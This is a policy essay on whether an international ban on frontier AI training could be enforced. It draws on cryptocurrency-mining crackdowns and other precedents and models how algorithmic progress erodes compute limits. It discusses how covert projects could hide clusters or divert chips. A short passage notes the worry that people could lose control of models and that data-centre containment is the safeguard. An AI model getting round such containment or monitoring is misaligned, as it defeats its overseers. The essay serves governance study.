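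Chinese authorities searched for cryptocurrency miners by looking for abnormal power use and for internet addresses in contact with mining pools, while small miners made deals with factories that would hide their power use, according to The Block's *China's escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021). Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) reports that one region opened a platform where the public could report mining, and soon afterwards proposed tough penalties for companies.

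In the coastal province of Jiangsu, officials found 4,502 IP addresses involved in cryptocurrency mining, some at businesses posing as ordinary data centres, according to Forkast. Their combined computing power was a little over 0.01 EH/s, about a three-thousandth of the national total in the Cambridge data for that September. Jiangsu was never a centre of mining, but the sweep seems to have caught mainly small operators. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions, Fortune (2021) reported.

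Neighbouring Zhejiang looked specifically for people mining cryptocurrency at the state's expense. Investigators screened 4,699 addresses, traced 184 of them to 77 public bodies and visited 20, according to CoinDesk (2021). They eventually found 34 state-owned bodies that had chosen to mine and 32 whose computers were mining because of malware. They punished 48 people, 21 of whom worked for the state or the Communist Party, Forkast reported.

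Later enforcement had some effect. Shutdowns in the western region of Xinjiang in December 2025 took about 13% of Chinese mining capacity offline, but Philpot thinks the operators mostly moved instead of giving up. China also left an obvious gap by letting companies keep selling mining machines. Canaan, which makes them, saw its sales inside the country rebound in 2025, according to Channels TV (2025). An AI agreement that controlled chip sales would not have that gap, at least for new chips.

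Malaysian police frequently raid cryptocurrency miners for stealing electricity, though mining itself is legal there. Between 2022 and May 2026 they carried out 3,049 raids, seized 75,578 machines and arrested 629 people, according to ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That is about one arrest for every five raids. The government has linked the theft to about 14,000 sites over five years, so even if police never raided the same site twice, they reached only about a fifth of them.

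This record makes it hard to believe that any government could keep the number of unregistered chips close to zero. It is less informative about large training runs. Cambridge describes the hidden mines as small and scattered, which costs miners nothing because each machine guesses independently and earns money from its first day. Sixteen AI chips on their own earn nothing until somebody has trained a useful model, and linking them to distant clusters wastes computing power. However, miners have to stay in contact with a pool, which is how Jiangsu found its 4,502 addresses, while a single AI cluster could train for months without sending anything over the internet.

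### Encryption, gene editing and nerve gas

Running a published model at home is closer to using encryption software, which scrambles messages to keep them private. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. His supporters later exported the program's code legally as a printed book, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into a computer. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

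The controls had worked on companies, though. For years, firms such as Netscape shipped deliberately weakened versions of their software to foreign customers because they had offices, shareholders and export licences to lose. A ban on AI would probably have a similar effect, with companies no longer publishing new models but individuals still sharing the old ones.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke the rules from inside a respectable profession. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Chinese guidelines forbade this, but he had forged an ethics approval and recruited couples through a patient group. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans and didn't alert the authorities. A journalist exposed the project only after the girls were born. In 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan,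 and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

He Jiankui's case resembles AI research more than large-scale training. He needed skill, a handful of colleagues and ordinary laboratory equipment, and no register of machines would have revealed him. A researcher who worked out a much cheaper way to train models could stay hidden just as easily. But He Jiankui wanted scientific fame, so he had to go public. Professional disgrace strongly deters people who want careers, and the world's reaction to him seems to have discouraged imitators. By the time he left prison in 2022, no other team was publicly known to have repeated the experiment.

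The closest parallel to a large secret training run is the attempt by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, to make the nerve gas sarin by the tonne. The cult had thousands of members, a great deal of money and several trained chemists. It bought chemicals through front companies and built a plant near Mount Fuji, reportedly for about $30 million, but the plant never worked properly. The cult still made enough sarin on a small scale to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

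There were signs that Aum Shinrikyo was making sarin months before it attacked the Tokyo subway. Neighbours complained about fumes from the cult's compound in July 1994, and that autumn police found traces of sarin's by-products in the soil nearby. But making sarin was not yet a crime in Japan, several police forces shared the case, and officials were wary of investigating a religious group. Police planned a raid for 22 March 1995, but the cult heard that they were planning something and carried out the attack two days earlier.

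A private AI project above MIRI's top limit would leave similar clues, such as suppliers, a building and staff with rare skills, but it would not give off a smell. Aum also shows that finding a project is not enough, since officials had evidence but no law that let them act on it quickly. An AI agreement could avoid that problem by making unregistered clusters illegal in themselves, so that police would not have to prove what the owner meant to do with them.

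### How many violators a government can tolerate

China can tolerate a million or so illegal cryptocurrency mining machines because each one only wastes a little electricity and helps someone move a little money abroad. Twice as many machines would do about twice the harm, so catching half of the miners solves about half of the problem.

If one successful AI project could cause a global disaster, catching half of the projects would be close to useless. Suppose that each project the police fail to stop has a 1% chance of producing something catastrophic. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year then depends on how many groups try and how many of them the police stop:

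| Serious attempts a year | Police stop 50% | Police stop 90% | Police stop 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 39% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 63% | 10% |

The 1% is invented, but other figures would give much the same pattern. Cutting the number of groups able to try from 1,000 to 10 helps as much as having police stop 99% of them instead of none. Controls on new chips achieve that cut, but no police force has ever stopped 99% of attempts at a popular crime.

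For now, however, most violations would produce nothing stronger than the models anyone can download, so they would not belong in this table. The people responsible are more like the miners, and a sensible agency would fine the ones it came across and reserve its detectives for groups with hundreds of chips. That approach is safe only if officials know roughly at what scale violations become dangerous, and nobody knows that yet.

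### The surveillance objection

Critics fear that a government trying to stop every project would end up watching everyone. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers a technology so destructive and easy to use that any small group could devastate civilisation. Threats of punishment would not deter everybody, so the only protection left would be to stop nearly every attempt before it succeeds. Bostrom imagined a society where everyone wears a device that films them constantly, while software and officials watch for suspicious behaviour. He argued that there might be no safer choice if such a technology existed, though he didn't call for this surveillance.

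The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued the opposite in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), saying that licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail to prevent misuse, and would concentrate power in the few companies and agencies that kept access to the best models. A freeze partly meets this objection, because nobody would get the stronger models. But officials would still hold registers of computers, lists of researchers and the power to decide which calculations were legal.

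Limits on speech are a more immediate problem than cameras. MIRI's draft forbids people to publish, teach, fund, supervise or encourage prohibited research. The technical body decides what counts as prohibited. In an emergency, its director can change the definition immediately, and the change can last up to thirty days before the United States and China have to agree to it. A computer scientist could therefore be barred from presenting a paper that was lawful when they wrote it earlier that day.

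American courts might not allow the government to enforce such a ban. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over the encryption rules, and federal judges agreed that computer code is a form of speech. But the government claims that some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. It relied on that claim in 1979 to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the claim. The courts also haven't settled whether the government can force companies to open up their chips. As Bernabei and colleagues recount, the FBI paid outsiders to break into the iPhone that Apple refused to unlock, so no judge had to decide.

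Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse chip tracking, training inspections and lists of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because as few as one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which might give them unrivalled power. They would limit abuse by keeping the agency's authority narrow, making its work transparent and sharing control among several countries. Their argument will persuade people who think superintelligence is near and controllable, but others will object that it accepts a certain loss of liberty to avoid a speculative one. Shared control may not reassure these critics much either, because American and Chinese officials would interview each other's scientists.

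Very few people would need watching. Almost no private individual owns more than sixteen H100 chips. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the wider group who attend the top AI conferences numbers only about 70,000. By comparison, roughly four million Americans hold security clearances, which involve background checks and a duty to report foreign contacts. Governments also already station inspectors at private businesses. American meat plants, for example, cannot slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. Putting inspectors in big data centres and holding a few thousand researchers to the rules that weapons scientists follow would be unpleasant for those affected, but it would leave nearly everyone else alone.

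This seems right for an agreement signed soon, as long as dangerous training still requires large runs. If better methods made such training possible on gaming computers, the agency would have to choose between watching millions of homes and giving up. The reply also depends on the skills staying rare. Scher and colleagues think that millions of people, possibly tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and an existing model that is good enough at research could make up for much of the expertise they lack. They also concede that a completely different approach to building AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

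Politics could also undermine limits on surveillance. After the first serious violation, voters and foreign governments would demand wider powers, and an agency that had missed one project would struggle to argue that it was already watching enough people. In a country without independent courts, the police could freely use a list of researchers to find dissidents, and the agreement would give them a respectable reason to keep the list.

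### Governments that look away

A government might also enforce the rules badly on purpose. Russia has long tolerated criminal hackers who attack only foreigners, and it can deny responsibility for what they do. A party to an AI agreement could treat a private laboratory the same way. It would leave the owner alone, secretly receive the results, and claim not to have known if foreign inspectors found the chips. It would have less control over the work than in a covert project of its own, but its denials would be much more plausible.

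Venezuela has a cruder version of this arrangement for Bitcoin. It reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet its mining power rose by about a fifth over roughly the same months. Philpot quotes a specialist who says the state itself runs the overwhelming majority of the machines, on electricity the grid cannot otherwise use, while the police pursue private miners. In China, the evidence points more to local indifference than to a plan. Provinces with spare electricity and half-empty data centres gain from a paying customer despite Beijing's ban. South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) attributes the revival to cheap electricity and a boom in data-centre building.

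Other countries would find it hard to tell whether a government was neglecting enforcement deliberately or was just bad at it. MIRI's draft caps challenge inspections at 20 per country per year, which would be plenty for a few large sites but far too few to test whether the police were looking for hundreds of small ones. Other parties could learn more from the results of enforcement. If they reported a suspicious building and local police took three months to visit it, or if smugglers kept advertising chips and nobody was ever arrested, they would have reason to suspect the government. Negotiators could make such suspicions easier to act on by setting a deadline for closing any unregistered cluster that another party had reported. A government that missed the deadline would be in breach, without anyone having to prove that it had known about the cluster all along.

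## How better algorithms and hardware would weaken the ban over time

Even governments that enforced the agreement honestly would find it harder to enforce every year. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress, and chips keep getting faster. The compute needed to train a dangerous model would fall towards the fixed limit set in the agreement.

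### How fast a fixed limit decays

Suppose that some capability takes C FLOP to train today, and that better methods divide this by r every year. After t years it takes C/r^t. It falls to a smaller amount, L, after

t = ln(C/L) ÷ ln(r)

years. Let C be 10^24 FLOP, the top limit in MIRI's draft, and suppose methods improve threefold a year. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10^23 next year and 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. After 4.2 years it would take 10^22, which anyone may use without permission. After 5.5 years it would take 2.5 × 10^21, one top gaming card's output in a year (leaving aside the card's small memory).

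Faster chips shorten these times. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, at about 32-fold in ten years, or 1.4-fold a year. The last column assumes that gaming cards keep improving at that rate.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until 16 H100s could do it in a year | Years until it takes 10^22 FLOP | Years until one gaming card could do it in a year | The same, with faster gaming cards |
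|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.5 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| 2-fold | 2.3 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| 1.5-fold | 4.0 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 8.0 |

The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but not for long. Scher and colleagues point out that if progress is threefold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch also shrinks threefold a year. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a fifth of an H100 after four years, which is equivalent to a single gaming card.

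The table makes the problem look more urgent than it is, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP today is weaker than many that anyone can download. The time available depends on the gap between the limit and the compute needed to train a dangerous model. If a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP today, it would fit under MIRI's limit after 6.3 years if the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, or after 17 years if it fell by a factor of 1.5. Each further tenfold increase in the gap would add 2.1 or 5.7 years, respectively. This is probably the best argument for a limit that looks needlessly strict when the agreement is signed.

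MIRI's draft agreement counts chips in H100-equivalents, so faster AI chips would not increase the computing power an owner may legally keep. But they would make an illegal cluster cheaper and smaller, and it would use less power, so it would be easier to hide. The chips for a 90-day training run of 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million at 2025 prices. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for an equally capable model threefold each year, the cost would fall to $100,000 in 4.2 years, or in 3.2 years if chips also got 1.4 times cheaper for the same speed each year. If algorithms cut the compute needed only 1.5-fold each year, the same fall would take 11.4 years, or 6.1 years with cheaper chips.

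The draft would therefore ban research into better AI chips and better ways to make them, and would let the Executive Council cap yearly production. Scher and colleagues suggest also restricting research on consumer chips that train AI efficiently, including gaming hardware, if they became a threat. But this would put the agreement in conflict with a very large number of people who want better games.

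### Where the threefold figure comes from

The threefold figure slightly rounds up an estimate for the years 2012 to 2023. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 results from two standard tests of how well language models predict text. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score had halved every eight to nine months, which is a 2.5- to 2.8-fold reduction each year. They also attributed 60% to 95% of recent performance gains to larger models and more data, which a cap on compute would cut off, and only 5% to 40% to better methods.

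*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines which inventions made AI training more efficient. Ho's team had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over about a decade, and the paper could account for about 3,360-fold, or 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to train a 10^24-operation model would take 5.7 years to fall to 10^22 operations, instead of 4.2.

Nearly three-quarters of this progress, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That share implies a gain of about 350-fold from the transformer alone. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on.

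The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. The paper suggests that for runs of only 10^16 FLOP, all the decade's inventions together may have brought as little as a 20-fold improvement. That is 1.35-fold a year, which is slower than Moore's law. At that rate, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take 15 years.

If most algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs, a cap on run size would lose its effect more slowly, because evaders confined to small runs would benefit less from each new method. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and saw this as a reason not to worry much about small laboratories.

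This is partly right, but 10^16 FLOP is a tiny amount. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in under two seconds. A serious evader would use 10^22 FLOP or more, where the gains must lie somewhere between the two extremes. A method that helps only at large scale may also take little compute to discover. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, estimated its largest training run at about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. That is less than 1/400 of the level at which MIRI's draft begins to require approval, so the draft's compute rules alone would not have required anyone to report the run.

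A smooth yearly rate is also a poor guide if progress comes mostly in jumps. Another 350-fold improvement would immediately cut the computation needed for a training run from 10^24 FLOP to about 3 × 10^21, close to what one gaming card can do in a year, although the gain would probably be smaller in runs of that size. Ho and colleagues estimate a much lower gain from the transformer, between 3-fold and 46-fold. Scher and colleagues use 7.2-fold, roughly two years of ordinary progress, and worry about jumps partly because they might come with little warning.

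One of Plan A's defenders replies, in the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that there have rarely been sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the leading companies use. For example, people have long tried to copy the brain's design without success. That is reassuring for the next few years, but less so for an agreement that might have to last thirty, since the eleven years that Ho and colleagues studied included at least one very large jump.

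Both studies cover pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. They leave out most of the progress since 2024, when developers began getting large gains from post-training and from letting models reason for longer before answering. I think 1.5-fold to threefold is a reasonable range for planning, but I don't have much confidence in either end.

### Banning the research

MIRI's draft would restrict research to try to prevent the advances that would weaken the ban. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no way around it.

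The technical body would classify restricted research as "controlled" or "banned". Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to review, and prevent banned research. The body could also restrict other approaches to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues note that today's models need far more data than a person does to learn the same thing, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

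The ban would hit the technical staff of the leading AI companies hardest. Scher and colleagues guess that there are 5,000 of them. Published papers and announcements for six models list a total of 2,708 contributors, and Scher and colleagues raised that number to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. The rules on chips cover more people, since the main hardware companies employ about a million, though perhaps only a few thousand do the crucial research.

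American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and someone from each researcher's own government could attend. The officials would also place auditors inside risky organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Anyone who found a forbidden result by accident could report it through a secure channel.

A more practical check would be to limit training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to methods on an approved list, and have inspectors read the code before each run. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done banned research. The technical body could also test the finished models. If they were getting better without more compute, it would know that methods were improving and could lower the limits.

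These checks would work well on people who want to keep a career in AI and need permission for a medium-sized training run. They would do little to stop a few researchers with ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues admit. The original transformer project would have been small enough to escape the checks.

The draft's main precedent is the American rule, dating from 1946, that information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the start. Officials decide case by case what people may publish. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can also order inventors not to disclose or even use their inventions. Scher and colleagues count hundreds of such orders on cryptography patents.

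Those laws show that a democracy can punish people for sharing technical knowledge, but they control who may learn it, and the weapons laboratories kept working. MIRI's rules would have to stop the work itself, including inside the governments that enforce them.

The Asilomar conference of 1975 is a closer comparison. Biologists there drew up voluntary guidelines for research that combined DNA from different organisms, ruling out some especially dangerous experiments. But they were giving up a small part of their field, while many AI researchers would lose most of theirs, along with very high salaries.

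The ban would be useful even if it only halved the pace of progress. Methods would then improve threefold every two years, every time in the calculation above would double, and the compute needed to train a 10^24 model would take 8.4 years to fall to 10^22. Stopping publication might achieve much of that slowdown. A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that most advances in AI came from researchers giving their discoveries away, as Google did with the transformer. A researcher working in secret, unable to publish or read other people's work, would presumably make slower progress.

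### Open research under Plan A

Plan A, by contrast, would make nearly all the code, methods and experiments of frontier projects public, according to *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*. Model weights and some of the training data would stay inside guarded data centres, where outgoing data would be capped at about one megabyte a second. A thief who controlled the whole connection could still copy out a one-terabyte model in about twelve days, so the cap would have to be one of several protections.

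The plan acknowledges that this would help covert projects. It gives rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each of three arrangements, and the last column shows what that could mean if legal projects improved their methods 100-fold.

| Arrangement | Share of progress that leaks | Improvement a covert project would get |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly everything | 67% | about 22-fold |
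| Keep research inside guarded sites, but let staff go home | 47% | about 9-fold |
| Keep the researchers inside too, with no outside contact | 14% | about 2-fold |

The last column applies the shares on a logarithmic scale, which seems the natural way to read them. The middle arrangement leaks so much because people can memorise a method and take it with them when they leave. Even full publication would not pass on all the progress, since some of it comes from huge datasets that are harder to copy.

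They recommend openness anyway, because they think bad regulation is more dangerous than covert projects. If everyone could see the research, outside experts could check a company's claim that its model was safe, and far more people would be looking for signs of cheating in the declared data centres. Companies would also have less reason to search for risky new methods, since their competitors would get them immediately.

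*AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would limit leaks mainly by holding back the development of new methods. The two governments would instead get most of the improvement in legal models from extra chips, which a covert project can't copy.

The critic who wanted to stop researchers giving discoveries away thinks this is a mistake, because he expects an open research community to find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on data centres would not help after that. Another reader asked what secrecy would achieve if American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, as the critic proposed, since both governments would know the method and either could use it in secret.

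I think the critic is right about private groups and small states, which would benefit from a secret only if it were published. The second reader is right about the two governments that matter most. Publication does less damage if the fear is that a rival will dominate, because legal projects with many more chips would stay ahead of a hidden one. It does more damage if the fear is that somebody, anywhere, will lose control of a superintelligence, because that could still happen after a better-supervised project had built one first.

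*Additional Research for Plan A* raises a third possibility, holding AI back mainly by limiting compute instead of methods, and calls this more enforceable than Plan A itself. This approach would avoid policing ideas and leave fewer chips for anyone to misuse if the deal collapsed. But the limit would then weaken as fast as researchers could improve their methods.

### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that people do the research, but AI is doing a growing share of it. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

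If Claude's 26% of the work took no human time, the same staff could get through 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much. If methods then improved 1.35 times as fast, progress would rise from threefold to 4.4-fold a year, and the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take 3.1 years instead of 4.2. At a 90% share, the staff could do ten times as much work. Experiments also need chips, which an agreement would make scarce, so the real effect would be smaller.

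MIRI's draft agreement lets existing models keep running, but its reason for this is out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Scher and colleagues also wrote that a model able to automate much of AI development would require controls on inference too. Anthropic's figures suggest that an agreement signed now would need those controls from the first day or very soon after.

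Controls on inference are possible in monitored data centres. Many AI companies already screen users' requests to catch people trying to make biological weapons, and could also screen for banned AI research. Scher and colleagues don't know how complete this screening is, or whether it would still work on more capable models. A request to speed up ordinary code can also look much like a request to speed up AI training.

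Plan A addresses this problem by sorting uses by risk. Models that do AI research would run only inside the audited research centres. Operators would have to keep records when models were used for other dangerous work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. Fully private use, with no records kept, would be available only for models behind the frontier.

Another critic of Plan A, in the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, does not believe any such system could hold. He argues that a world with millions of AI systems as able as the best human experts would produce superintelligence within a few years, regardless of the rules. The defender replies that legal research would be fully visible, and that a covert project would struggle to use the legal models for its own research without being noticed. This reply addresses cheating by humans, but the critic's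 worry is that people would lose control of the models themselves. To prevent that, the plan depends on how well the data centres can contain the models.

Controls on data centres would not reach open-weight models on private machines, and sixteen H100s can run hundreds of copies of a good one. This may not matter much yet, because open models trail the best closed ones by about half a year, and half a year before August, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. At that lag, however, models as good as August's could be free to download by the spring of 2027. If the agreement came after that, private groups would permanently keep models that can assist with research at that level.

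### How long monitoring could stay ahead

How quickly the ban would weaken depends mostly on how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model at the time of signing, and nobody knows that. This table shows how long it would be before an unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could train such a model in a year.

| Compute needed at signing (FLOP) | At 3-fold progress a year | At 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
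| 10^26 | 6 years | 15 years |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 21 years |
| 10^28 | 10 years | 27 years |
| 10^30 | 14 years | 38 years |

Published estimates of how long a ban would work mostly fall between one and three decades. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a government that hid 1.5% of its chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. He also expects chips and methods to improve until a dangerous model needs only the sort of hardware a university owns. After that, two countries that don't trust each other could no longer make a deal, because anyone might be hiding a few machines. He thinks governments should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two, before either happens.

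Plan A's defender in the online discussion gives about a 10% chance that a covert project would match top human experts before 2040 without being detected, though he thinks the deal is much more likely to fail for political reasons. His estimate assumes that the project has about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. If better algorithms tripled the project's efficiency each year, they would make up for that shortage in 3.1 years. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold each year, it would take 8.4 years. The project would then only have caught up to where those companies were when the deal began, so a window of more than ten years is plausible if governments do slow algorithmic progress, but looks optimistic if they don't.

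The hidden share of the world's chips could also be larger than he assumes. A passage from Plan A's supplements, quoted under *Additional Research for Plan A*, estimates that a well-run Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. A reader there puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. At 40% of peak speed, those could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, roughly 20,000 times MIRI's top limit. A project that size could break the limit with existing methods. Algorithmic progress matters more for private evaders and small states, who can't get the chips.

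The most hopeful estimate comes from a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement. He favours heavy restrictions on the supply of compute, without a ban on better methods, and thinks this could delay dangerous AI by 15 to 30 years in many cases. At the historical threefold rate, even a 15-year delay is possible only if a dangerous model would take about 3 × 10^30 FLOP to train today, some 6,000 times as much as Grok 4 took. His estimate therefore holds only if a shortage of chips also slows the research, as he expects. That seems likely, given how many experiments AI companies run, but nobody has measured how much the research would slow.

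In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that new methods could make it less effective. They don't say when monitoring would fail. If the computing power needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, a limit that took effect in late 2027 would have to be nine times lower than one set in late 2025 to hold back the same models.
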